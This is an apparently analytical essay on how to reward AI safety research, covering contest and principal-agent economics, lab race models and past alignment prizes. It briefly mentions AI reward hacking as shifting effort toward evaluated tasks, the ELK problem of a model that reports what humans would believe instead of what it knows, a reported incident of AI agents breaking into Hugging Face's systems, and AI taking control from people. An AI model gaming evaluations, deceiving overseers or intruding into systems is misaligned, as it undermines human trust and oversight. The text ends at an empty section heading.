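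Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing tasks between people by how easy they are to measure. In their model of two equally able workers, the best arrangement gives one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong bonuses, and the other the hard-to-measure tasks, with weaker bonuses and a lighter workload. A safety funder could reward one team for its scores and pay another team a salary to check them. But Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that some tasks are hard to separate, such as producing a lot and producing it well. A researcher makes many small choices while running an experiment, and a later checker may not see them.

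A funder can also encourage unmeasured work by reducing the reward for work that competes with it. Suppose that e₁ is capability work and e₂ is safety work that nobody can measure. In the original example, cutting the capability bonus from 5 to 2.5 raises safety work from 3.3 to 5. Parity could therefore come partly from lower rewards for capability work, although a company that cut them alone might lose staff to rivals. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should restrict outside work most tightly when they cannot measure performance in the main job. An institute that pays people a salary to check safety results might therefore have reason to keep them out of prize contests.

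*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask argument to AI alignment, with an AI system in place of the worker. In its model, the system shifts its effort towards whatever the developer evaluates.

### Effort in a winner-takes-all contest

A bonus pays for every unit of measured work, but a contest pays only the winner. Economists often describe contests with a formula from Gordon Tullock. If entrant i makes an effort xᵢ, their chance of winning is

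xᵢ^ε / (x₁^ε + x₂^ε + … + xₙ^ε)

The number ε measures how much effort affects the result. When ε is 0, every entrant has the same chance of winning. When ε is 1, an entrant who makes a tenth of the total effort has a one-in-ten chance.

Take the case where ε is 1 and measure effort in dollars. An entrant who spends x when the others together spend X expects to gain V·x/(x + X) − x, where V is the prize. Spending another dollar pays as long as V·X/(x + X)² is more than 1. If n identical entrants all reason this way, each spends (n − 1)V/n². Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, gives a more general version, ε(n − 1)V/(n²c), where c is the cost of a unit of effort and ε is at most 1. A $1 million prize then produces these results:

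| Entrants | Spending by each | Total spending | Average profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| 5 | $160,000 | $800,000 | $40,000 |
| 10 | $90,000 | $900,000 | $10,000 |
| 100 | $9,900 | $990,000 | $100 |

Going from 10 entrants to 100 raises total effort by only 10% and cuts each entrant's effort by almost nine tenths. This may suit a problem that anyone might solve with a lucky idea, but it is much less suitable for one that takes a team two years. Erratic judging also reduces effort. If ε falls to ½, each of ten entrants spends $45,000 instead of $90,000.

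The exact figures depend on the formula's debatable assumption that the ratio between two entrants' chances of winning stays the same when a third withdraws. Corchón shows with a three-team sports league that this can fail, because a team may owe its lead to its results against the one that leaves. It could also fail in research, where if two of three teams follow the same approach and one drops out, the other may gain most of the departing team's chance of winning.

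Corchón also counts spending to influence the jury as part of an entrant's effort. Entrants work on whatever impresses the judges, so a contest can draw effort away from checking just as a bonus can.

### Why cautious or poor researchers stay out

The table above assumes that entrants care only about their average winnings. *Risk aversion in symmetric and asymmetric contests* (Cornes and Hartley, 2008) studies entrants who dislike risk. Equally cautious entrants put in less effort than the formula predicts if they are also "prudent", which roughly means that they save more when their future is uncertain. Without prudence, risk aversion can raise or lower effort. When all entrants are alike and behave alike, each still puts in less effort as the number of entrants grows. When many entrants differ in their caution, competition tends to drive out the more cautious ones.

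Even identical people may make different choices in a contest. In an example by Cornes and Hartley, ten equally cautious people can each spend 5.6% of the prize in one equilibrium. In another equilibrium of the same contest, three spend 18.4% each and seven stay out. Low turnout therefore does not prove that the people who stayed out were less able or less interested.

For Tullock's formula with ε equal to 1, Cornes and Hartley show that a person stays out once the others' total spending reaches (u(V) − u(0))/u′(0), where V is the prize and u(c) is the person's satisfaction from gaining c dollars. If a researcher must pay all the costs of entering from savings of W, and satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same satisfaction, this limit is W·ln(1 + V/W). For a $1 million prize, the limit is about $240,000 for a researcher with $100,000 in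 savings, $693,000 for one with $1 million and $912,000 for one with $5 million.

Two rivals who ignored risk would spend $500,000 between them, so the researcher with $100,000 would not make even a small effort to compete with them. The researcher with $1 million would enter against three such rivals but not four. A different attitude to risk would change these limits, but savings would still matter as long as people's caution depended on their wealth. Researchers whose employers cover their costs are in much the same position as rich ones, so an open contest may mostly attract people who already have good jobs.

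Smaller prizes reduce this problem. If the funder splits the $1 million into ten prizes of $100,000, the researcher with $100,000 in savings will enter one of the contests as long as the others together spend less than about $69,000 on it. That is 69% of the prize, compared with 24% for the single large prize, so the researcher will enter against three rivals who ignore risk. This is another reason to prefer several prizes, as Rethink Priorities does.

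The contest formula also assumes that people judge their chances correctly. *Overconfidence in Tullock contests* (2025) cites experiments in which overconfident people were more likely to choose competitive settings. A funder may therefore attract many entrants but miss cautious people who would have done better work.

### Paying for early failure

Good safety research may require methods that will probably fail. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) studies how to pay for such work. In his model, a researcher can shirk, use a familiar method or try a new one in each of two periods. The funder sees only whether each period ends in success or failure, and cannot fine the researcher.

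In Manso's main numerical case, the familiar method succeeds 50% of the time and shirking 25%. The new method's chance of success is unknown but initially estimated at 30%. One success raises the estimate to 70%, and one failure lowers it to 13%. A researcher who explores tries the new method first, keeps it if it succeeds and returns to the familiar method if it fails.

Exploring produces 0.86 successes on average over the two periods, compared with 1 from using the familiar method throughout. But if at least three colleagues could switch to the new method in the second period after it succeeded, exploring would produce more successes overall. Manso makes the same general point about teams. Exploring would also be more attractive over a longer period.

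Suppose that both methods cost the researcher one unit of effort per period. The cheapest way to get the familiar method is to pay 4 units for each success. Under this rule, a researcher who explores earns 3.44 on average instead of 4 for the same effort, so nobody explores. Manso's formulas give a very different contract for exploring:

| First period | Second period | Pay for using the familiar method | Pay for exploring |
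|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 8 | 13.3 |
| Success | Failure | 4 | 0 |
| Failure | Success | 4 | 4.7 |
| Failure | Failure | 0 | 0.7 |

Under the exploring contract, a researcher who fails twice earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. The funder pays nothing for an early success alone because the familiar method is more likely to produce one. It pays a little for an early failure because the new method fails 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the familiar method. A researcher who shirks fails even more often, so the funder must also offer a large reward for two successes to keep the researcher working. On average, the exploring contract costs the funder 4.67 units, compared with 4 for the familiar method.

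Manso finds that paying for failure makes sense only when the familiar method is much less likely to fail than the new one, so that an early failure is better evidence of exploring than two successes are. In other cases, the funder should pay nothing for an early failure and give a larger reward for later success.

The funder must also commit to the second payment from the start. In the numerical case, a series of one-period contracts could get the researcher to explore only if the new method took less than about 28% as much effort as the familiar one. A safety funder who decides each year whether to renew a grant may therefore push researchers towards low-risk projects. The researcher also needs quick feedback to know whether to keep the new method. Threatening to end the funding after one failure discourages shirking but can also discourage exploring.

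These results count against some of the proposed prizes. An annual best-paper award pays for early success, so it may favour familiar methods. The rolling hindsight prize pays much later, but gives nothing to a researcher whose promising idea failed. Delaney's smaller prizes for promising failures come closer to Manso's contract, especially if the funder also promises a large reward for success later.

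*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) combines the multitask problem with search over time. An investor can reward success but cannot see which approach the entrepreneur is working on. The entrepreneur bears the full cost of widening the search but gets only part of the value, and so has a reason to try too few new approaches.

### How much depends on motives and measurement

The results of the multitask example depend heavily on the researcher's own motivation. Without a bonus, each unit of effort was worth 10 to the researcher. If it were worth only 5, a bonus of 5 would end all checking, while the same bonus leaves the more motivated researcher's work with a value of 44. If it were worth nothing, the researcher would never check anything, and no bonus for the benchmark would change that. In this example, the bonus that produces the most value for the funder is a quarter of what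 a unit of effort is worth to the researcher, so a funder who offers everyone the same bonus will probably set it too high for some researchers and too low for others.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also treat this motivation as fixed. If a bonus of 2.5 made the researcher care less about the work, lowering the 10 to 8, the funder would get about 32, less than the 44 it gets without a bonus. The model cannot show whether money has this effect on scientists. That has to be tested by experiment.

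Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the best bonus can be exactly the same for a measure with random error as for one without it that the worker can manipulate at some cost. A funder may therefore have to keep bonuses small because of gaming, even if the scores are precise.

Measuring the checking makes a bigger difference. If the funder in the original example could pay a bonus of 5 for both tasks, the researcher would do 10 units of each, and the value would be 100 instead of 44. A funder might therefore gain more from paying for audits and repeated experiments than from raising the bonus for benchmark scores.

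Manso's results change in a similar way. They are much the same for researchers who dislike risk, but if an early success could be very large, the funder might reward that too. A funder with some evidence about which method the researcher used should pay partly for the method and partly for the results. Only a funder who could see exactly what the researcher did could pay them to try the new method and have no reason to pay for results.

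## Whether rewards for safety survive a race between labs, in theory

Even if a reward scheme speeds up safety research and the findings are sound, the labs that use them still compete. A lab can use a better safety technique to lower its risk at the same pace of development, or to develop faster at the same risk. In the earlier game between two labs, findings that helped both equally left them both racing. But that game has only one round, so neither lab can respond to its rival or wait for safety research to catch up.

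### Keeping level with a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g, a fraction of full speed. There is no danger while both firms' systems are at or below the threshold. If either firm goes above it, both risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits. In this model, pacing means staying level with the threshold.

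Each firm's profits grow at a rate α when it develops at full speed and shrink at a rate β when its rival does. If α = 0.5 and β = 0.3 per year, profits grow by 0.2 a year when both firms race. If both firms pace and g = 0.5, profits grow by only 0.1 a year.

In the simplest version, the hazard, or yearly rate of disaster, is the same however far a firm is above the threshold. A hazard of 0.10 means a chance of a little under 10% in a year. Racing then adds 0.1 to yearly growth and costs the hazard, so it pays better than pacing only if the hazard is below 0.10. In general, pacing is an equilibrium only if

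hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Below this cutoff, either firm does better by abandoning the threshold and racing, whatever its rival does. Faster safety research lowers the cutoff because pacing firms give up less growth. When g is 0.9, a hazard of 0.02 is enough to make pacing an equilibrium.

Racing can be an equilibrium at the same time. Suppose that a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. The leader could avoid the danger for a while by slowing to the speed of the threshold, but it would give up (1 − g)α of its own growth, and the danger would return once the rival caught up. As long as the hazard is no more than (1 − g)α, the leader prefers to race. The example gives these ranges:

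| Speed of safety progress (g) | Racing is the only one of the two that is an equilibrium | Both are equilibria | Pacing is the only one of the two that is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Hazard below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.25 | Above 0.25 |
| 0.9 | Hazard below 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.05 | Above 0.05 |

If the hazard is 0.04, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 makes pacing possible but leaves racing possible too. Between the two cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. Each firm has to expect the other to pace. A threat can support that expectation if each firm paces as long as the other does and races forever once either stops pacing.

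If the hazard is 0.15, racing is no longer an equilibrium after the same increase in g. This result depends on the assumption that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If the hazard instead grows in proportion to that distance, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to full speed. When safety research is nearly as fast as the firms, racing moves them away from the threshold only slowly, so it adds little growth but also little danger, and the tradeoff between the two hardly changes. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 0.3 a year, their formulas imply that racing remains an equilibrium at any g if each year of full-speed work above the threshold adds no more than 0.05 to the hazard.

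Fudenberg and Koh do not model rewards, so treating a reward scheme as a rise in g is an inference. In their model, the threshold rises by itself and firms do no safety research. A scheme would raise g only if total safety progress sped up after labs had adjusted their own spending and the findings actually made AI safer. Under those conditions, the model implies that rewards for safety make pacing easier to sustain but do not make labs choose it.

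### Late starts and hidden progress

Pacing may not begin if the firms are already far above the threshold, because they would have to wait in danger, without growing, until safety research caught up. How long they are willing to wait depends on g. Suppose the hazard is constant at 0.15, the discount rate is 0.3 and the two firms are level. They will pause if they are less than about half a year of full-speed work above the threshold when g = 0.5, or up to about ten months when g = 0.6. A scheme that speeds up safety research therefore widens the range in which firms would stop, but they will already be outside that range if the scheme starts too late.

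The calculation also assumes that each firm can see how capable its rival's systems are, but real labs use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh study a version in which a firm's progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed delay. A firm can then race in secret, and by the time its rival notices, the rival cannot catch up.

With the same numbers, the threat of a later race keeps both firms pacing only if the delay is at most 1.8 years when g is 0.5, or 4.2 years when g is 0.6. Faster safety research therefore also makes secrecy less damaging. A funder could also try to keep the firms pacing by shortening the delay, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, track research inside the firms. Pacing is possible at any delay if the hazard is above (1 − g)α, but it cannot be an equilibrium, however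 short the delay, if the hazard is below the lower cutoff.

### How much of the safety gain labs give back

Fudenberg and Koh show which outcomes are possible but don't estimate how dangerous a race would be. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) quantifies a race between three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The "prize" is commercial leadership of the market, not an award from a funder, and a lab that arrives first is more likely to get it.

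Each of the three labs chooses how much of its computing power to devote to capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and customers use the rest. Safety knowledge lowers the danger at every later stage. More capability research shortens the takeoff period but leaves less time to build up that knowledge. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. The danger is the hazard added up over the whole period, and a total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A racing lab requires a reduction of about 0.083, made up of three parts:

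- 0.0025 because profits that arrive later are worth less.
- 0.005 because the lab's own decision counts only its third of the danger that its research adds.
- 0.075 because delay lowers its chance of commercial leadership.

If a common rule set the same research share for every lab, delay would not change who was ahead, and the labs would count the whole danger. They would then accept a month of delay for a reduction of 0.0025. The two ways of choosing lead to very different races:

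| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed does not affect commercial leadership | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that allows at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A share of 0.06% almost stops capability research. The labs still finish because computing power doubles every six months in the model, so even a tiny share is eventually enough.

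Gan then makes safety research more productive, which is the closest the model comes to a successful reward scheme. The labs respond by racing faster:

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe if labs kept their old pace | Research share that racing labs choose | Chance of catastrophe after they respond | Chance under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
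| 25% higher | 63.0% | 61.3% | 66.1% | 4.9% |
| 50% higher | 51.1% | 78.1% | 59.1% | 4.3% |
| Twice as high | 31.6% | 95.0% | 44.0% | 3.5% |

The faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. The remaining gain is large, so better safety research makes the world safer in this model even though labs exploit it. But if labs race, the chance of catastrophe is 44% with safety research twice as productive, compared with 5.8% under a common rule and no improvement in safety research.

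Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety has a similar effect. Safety research has diminishing returns in the model, so five times the computing power produces only about 62% more knowledge. The labs also put all their remaining computing power into capability research, raising its share from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75.0% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, it falls to 4.1%.

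One lab acting carefully on its own cannot replace the common rule. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve.

Gan does not model payments from a funder, but the formulas give a rough estimate of what it would cost to pay labs for restraint. Arriving a month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by about 2.75%, while the lab's share of the extra danger lowers it by less than 0.1% at the common rule's pace. A funder would therefore have to pay each lab about 2.7% of its value for the last month of delay, which is more than $13 billion for a lab worth $500 billion. As in the earlier game, a payment that the lab could collect without slowing down would not help.

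Reducing the advantage of arriving first works better in the model. If a head start counts for half as much, the labs spend 8% on research, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. Gan also finds that racing labs would slow to the common rule's pace if every lab published its capability findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and published findings would also reach foreign rivals.

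These figures all come from illustrative inputs. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes that racing labs spend 50% on research and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share, though no strength produces it for a takeoff shorter than about 13 months. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the gap between racing and the rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

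Gan's labs also choose one research share for the whole period, so unlike Fudenberg and Koh's firms, they cannot threaten to race if a rival does. They do not choose their safety spending, and customer revenue does not affect their decisions. The size of the give-back could therefore be quite different in practice. Its direction is more plausible, because a lab that can go faster at the same risk has a reason to do so in any contest that rewards speed.

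### Subsidies to the labs

Tax credits and grants of computing power would reward the labs themselves. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model what happens when computing power becomes cheaper. Labs in the model buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance improves a lab's chance of winning the market, but a disaster harms every lab and leaves no winner.

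The result depends on how much harder it becomes to keep a system safe as its performance improves. Jensen and colleagues call the strength of this effect θ. Suppose that performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power a lab spends on them, and that every lab quadruples both kinds of spending. Performance then doubles, and the odds of avoiding a disaster halve if θ is 2 but rise by 41% if θ is 0.5. For identical labs in this example, a subsidy for everyone makes disaster more likely only when θ is above 1.

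Subsidizing only one lab can have different effects. A moderate subsidy may make disaster more likely because it intensifies the competition. A very large one puts the lab so far ahead that its rivals can hardly compete, so it can spend its cheap computing power on safety. In the model, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100% as that lab's computing power becomes almost free. This holds only if labs want better performance solely to beat their rivals. A lab that also values having powerful AI sooner would keep pursuing performance. The policy would also give one company control of the market.

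Subsidising the most careful lab can also backfire. Jensen and colleagues define a careful lab as one that believes safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful lab is better than subsidising its rival when the labs' beliefs differ greatly, but it often does harm when they differ only a little.

A lab can also count as more careful because it expects to lose more from a disaster. In that case it is often better to subsidise the less careful lab. When that lab falls behind, it cuts corners to catch up, whereas a more careful lab gives up less safety to compete. Subsidising the less careful lab reduces the pressure on it to take risks.

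These results come from solving the model for many combinations of parameter values, so they are patterns that haven't been proven to hold in general. They also concern computing power that a lab can use for anything. A credit that only safety research could earn might work better, but only to the extent that labs couldn't use it to free up money for performance.

### When customers notice the errors

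Competition has a better effect in Tsoy's model, where the firms that use an AI system pay for its everyday errors. Closer competition can still lower total safety spending, because it leaves the firms with less profit to invest.

The provider of the AI system may still invest too little. The firms would collectively pay it to do more, but each negotiates its fee separately, so none pays for the extra work. Tsoy suggests that a government could subsidise the provider and recover part of the cost by taxing the industry.

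The earlier warning about such subsidies applies only while the firms add their own safety training. If there are enough firms, the provider earns so much from safety that it does all the training, and subsidizing it then raises total safety training, though with diminishing returns. Suppose a firm's accidents fall with the square root of its effective training data, and the provider's data carries over to the firms' tasks at the same square-root rate. Halving the provider's cost then eliminates about 13% of the accidents that more training could prevent.

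In Tsoy's model, fines for accidents and minimum safety standards also raise investment, without requiring a government subsidy. But they lower the companies' profits, and if they are too strict, the provider may leave the market. These results don't carry over directly to catastrophic risks, which Tsoy excludes.

### Rewards and punishments between competitors

Labs could also reward each other. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, simulate a population of developers who either follow safety precautions or ignore them, and who tend to copy whoever does better. Developers who ignore precautions move faster but risk a disaster that wipes out everything they have gained. The developer who took the risk bears this loss, whereas in the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh everyone does.

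If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, the outcome without incentives depends on their chance of disaster:

- Above 78%, careful development spreads by itself.
- Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off if all were careful, but carelessness spreads.
- Below 33%, everyone is better off going fast, and everyone does.

Incentives are needed only in the middle range. A careful developer can reward another by sharing knowledge or staff, which speeds up the receiver and slows down the giver. Suppose careful developers normally move at speed 1, and a reward slows the giver by 0.5 and speeds up the receiver by 1. Rewarders can then displace careless developers when the chance of disaster is above 67%, compared with 78% for careful developers who give no rewards. But careful developers who accept help without giving any do better than those who give it, so rewarders remain rare, though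 they still help carefulness spread.

Punishment means slowing careless developers, for example by refusing to work with them or reporting them. In the middle range, it usually reduces carelessness at least as much as rewards do, even if it slows the punisher as much as the punished developer. Rewards do better only when they slow the giver a lot but speed up the receiver by much more. But very effective punishment can also suppress fast development in the low-risk range, where moving fast benefits everyone. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how high the risk is, and punishment when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medicines.

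Rewarding safety by helping a lab move faster has a drawback if the danger comes from the fastest lab, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Arbel's proposals to give careful labs quicker security clearances and government data would have the same drawback. A cash reward would avoid it only if the lab did not spend the cash on going faster.

An institution could also change its incentives over time. *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, by Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, cites research on cooperation in which an institution first rewards cooperators, then punishes non-cooperators once enough people cooperate. This policy established cooperation better than either incentive alone. For AI labs, it would mean paying those who adopt a safety technique early and fining the last few who refuse. But the research studied ordinary cooperation problems, where speed matters less than in a race.

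### Whether solving visible problems speeds up deployment

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know exactly where the safety threshold is, but real decision makers know about only some of the ways an AI system could fail. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, the computer engineer Wei Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they would probably not deploy an AI system until it was solved. An illegible problem is obscure or easy to overlook, so leaders may deploy the system with the problem unsolved.

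According to Dai, working on highly legible problems does little to prevent a global catastrophe and may make one more likely. Like capability research, it hastens the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level abilities), which leaves people less time to notice the illegible problems.

For example, suppose an AI system has one visible problem and one hidden one. Each year, there is a 20% chance that somebody finds and solves the hidden problem. A lab will deploy the system as soon as researchers solve the visible problem, which takes four years without a reward and two years with one. The chance that the hidden problem is still there at deployment is 41% without the reward and 64% with it.

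If this is right, it is a serious difficulty for reward schemes in particular, because the results a judge can recognise will tend to concern problems that leaders can recognise too. A prize with clear criteria for success would therefore draw researchers to the obstacles that are holding back deployment.

Critics doubt that visible problems hold labs back. Competitive pressure might lead a lab to deploy a system even if its leaders knew that it had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose that the lab in the example will deploy after two years regardless, because its rivals will. The hidden problem then has a 64% chance of remaining with or without the reward, but the reward gets the visible problem fixed before deployment, so it only helps.

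The objection therefore applies most strongly to labs that already pace themselves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing firms develop at g, the speed of safety research, so raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 makes them 80% faster. This does no harm if the threshold reflects all the dangers. But suppose research on visible problems advances at 0.9, research on hidden ones advances at 0.5, and the firms can see only the visible ones. After two years, they would be 0.8 years of full-speed work above the real threshold while believing they were on it.

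Gan's results also suggest that labs respond to safety progress by speeding up, but that this cancels only part of the safety gain. The objection holds in full only if speeding up cancels more than the whole gain. Gan's model can't show whether that would happen, because safety research in the model reduces every danger at once and so leaves no hidden problems.

Some people accept Dai's distinction but worry less about the effect on timing. One commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* says the argument is close to their own view, but sees little danger that progress on legible problems would create unfounded confidence and so use up the remaining time. Others think research should aim at problems that labs do not yet take seriously but will recognise before they deploy a very powerful system. Solving these early would give labs a method when they needed one, without removing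 an obstacle that is delaying them now. To reward this work, a funder would have to predict which problems labs will later recognise, which is harder than asking labs what they need today.

A scheme could instead reward people for making hidden problems visible. Breakers in a builder/breaker tournament do this when they show how an apparently safe proposal would fail, and so does a researcher who gets a model to misbehave in a new way. Such work can slow deployment by showing leaders a reason to wait. But the benefit may reverse once somebody solves the newly visible problem while others are still hidden. One participant in a discussion under *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* suggests that the most important hidden problem may be that decision makers do not realise they should look beyond the problems they can see. Technical prizes would not directly address this lack of awareness.

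Another argument for a similar conclusion concerns the labs' budgets. A lab spends on safety until more spending is no longer worth it, so outside work of the same kind mostly replaces what the lab would have done anyway, as it does for the firms in Tsoy's model. Work that prevents visible accidents also reduces the demand for safety, because such accidents lead companies, voters and governments to demand more of it. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, AI companies had stronger commercial reasons to invest in security.

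People who make this argument still see value in some safety research. They expect minor accidents to serve as warnings only until AI systems are able to take control from people. After that, nobody may be able to respond to a failure, so methods for restraining AI systems become very valuable. Before that point, preventing small accidents could do slight harm by removing a reason for governments to act. They therefore favour work that labs would not do themselves and that does not hide warnings, such as ambitious new approaches to alignment or technology for verifying treaties. Delaney also expects prizes to work best for verification technology.

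The argument has weak points, some of which its supporters acknowledge. Accidents harm people, and governments may respond to them badly or not at all unless somebody has a workable policy ready. Nobody knows when AI systems will be able to take control, so a funder who waits for warnings before paying for methods of restraining them may wait too long. Labs that care more about catastrophic risks may also spend the money they save on other safety work. Before offering a reward, a funder can ask whether a lab would soon have paid for the same result, which takes the argument into account without accepting all of it.

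## Alignment contests judged by experts

Since 2017, at least four schemes have paid for alignment research based on the judgement of people in the field. Other contests rank entries by a numerical score, but many alignment problems are still too vague for that. The main question about each scheme is whether somebody would have done the work anyway.

### The AI Alignment Prize

The AI Alignment Prize opened in November 2017 with money from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. After two months, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, in *From Announcement: AI alignment prize winners and next round*, called it a success. They had received more than 40 entries and paid out $15,000 instead of the planned $5,000. Three rounds later they closed it. LessWrong, the online forum that hosted the contest, gives these figures, to which the last column adds the average:

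| Round | Entries | Winners | Paid | Average paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

LessWrong puts the total at $50,000, but the four rounds add up to $60,000.

Entries fell by three quarters while the average payment per entry rose more than fivefold. In Tullock's model, a contest becomes more attractive when fewer rivals enter. One reader used similar reasoning to argue that the number of entries would level off above zero if the prize continued, but the organisers ended it before anyone could test this.

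One organiser thought novelty had drawn people to the early rounds. He doubted anyone would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000, and expected a prize ten times as large to attract mostly bad entries. More prestige might have helped, but the contest had little and lost more each time entries fell. Judging also took time, and he admitted that running a project that wasn't growing was no fun.

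One entrant had another explanation for the drop in entries. About 30 newcomers, this entrant suggested, had tried early on and given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could write. The entrant had felt the same in the second round and would probably have stopped if the prize had been the only motive. The figure of 30 is the number of entries in the first round minus the number in the last, so the explanation for why people left is a guess. Another reader lost interest because the money seemed to go to established people for work they would have done anyway.

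Someone who had never entered looked through the 16 awards and found no winner with a full-time job outside alignment. This person thought a competitive entry would take about a month, which their own job did not allow. At the second round's average, that month would have earned $405. One winner replied that he had been studying molecule design at the time and had worked on his idea for 5 to 10 hours a week. But he had developed it for an application to an alignment research centre and for a statistics project, so the prize had not prompted it.

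A defender of the prize thought a year was too short a test. If a few people produce most of the valuable research, established researchers will win the early money, and strong newcomers will put in the effort only once they trust that the prizes will continue. The defender wanted organisers to promise future rounds. Manso's model gives this some support, since in it a researcher explores a risky idea only if the later payment is certain.

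The clearest sign that the prize led to extra research is an essay setting out a "learning-theoretic" agenda for alignment. Its author disliked publishing anything without substantial theorems, and said that without the prize the essay would probably not exist or would have appeared much later. The author also offered to spend about four hours a week mentoring newcomers to the agenda. Another participant considered writing more for the prize but did no extra work.

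Judges can assess the quality of an entry but not whether its author wrote it for the money. One supporter thought an ideal prize would favour work that would not otherwise have happened, but saw no way to select for such work without strange side effects. A partial answer was to subtract from each prize any salary or grants the winner had already received for the work. An unfunded student would then receive a $10,000 prize in full, while someone whose employer had already spent $10,000 on the same research would receive nothing.

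By the end of the discussion, one organiser concluded that a prize for the best work was a poor use of the money. He thought beginners needed gradual rewards, such as a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring. Others replied that most people able to mentor were already doing so, and that money would not create more of them.

### The prize for eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting an AI system to answer truthfully about things it knows but people do not. Suppose a system has learned to predict what a security camera will show. A thief disconnects the camera and feeds the screen a recording of the undisturbed room. The system may know about the theft, but a person watching the screen sees nothing wrong.

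People can train the system only on questions they can answer themselves. On those questions, a system that reports what it knows gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person would believe, so training rewards both equally. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls the first a direct translator and the second a human simulator. Their answers differ only when something has fooled the people.

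In early 2022, ARC offered $5,000 to $50,000 for ways to train the honest system. *Prizes for ELK proposals* required each proposal to handle every counterexample that ARC had already described, so that a critic would need a new one to defeat it. For instance, a proposal to penalise complicated systems during training, in the hope that honesty is simpler than imitation, would have failed because ARC's list already included cases in which honest translation was far more complicated than simulating a person. Penalising slow systems would have failed too, because honest translation can also require far more computation.

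A proposal that met ARC's minimum standard earned $5,000 even if ARC could think of a new counterexample. The $50,000 prize was for an idea that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or could be defeated only with a new idea. Entrants could submit an outline to find out whether they were on the right track. These rules were more precise than those of the AI Alignment Prize, but ARC still awarded the money at its discretion.

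The rules also allowed ARC to publish an idea, with attribution and a counterexample, if several people submitted similar proposals. Every later entry then had to handle that counterexample as well. This spread knowledge while the contest was still running, which winner-takes-all prizes tend to discourage. It also meant that an idea that would have won $5,000 in January could win nothing in February. ARC gave another $11,000 to four people who had made proposals before the contest began.

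ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. More than a quarter of the proposals earned something, and the average proposal earned about $1,390. No proposal won the full $50,000. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* adds that ARC would have given Holden Karnofsky $15,000 but could not because he sat on its board. Excluding him protected the contest from a charge of favouritism, but his entry also shows that at least one strong proposal came from someone who already knew ARC well.

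ARC had said that a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and one exchange afterwards suggests that this sometimes worked. An unsuccessful entrant had proposed training several systems and then picking out the honest one. Others pointed out that a precise way of recognising the honest system could usually serve as a training rule too, so the proposal left the hard part unsolved. The entrant then decided that the approach was a dead end.

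The contest seems to have been less useful as a source of solutions. One observer wrote a year later that they knew of no entry that ARC had found both new and extremely promising. ARC later released a paper on the "presumption of independence", the practice of treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise, and described it as central to its approach to ELK. It is unclear whether any entry influenced that paper.

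### The AI Alignment Awards

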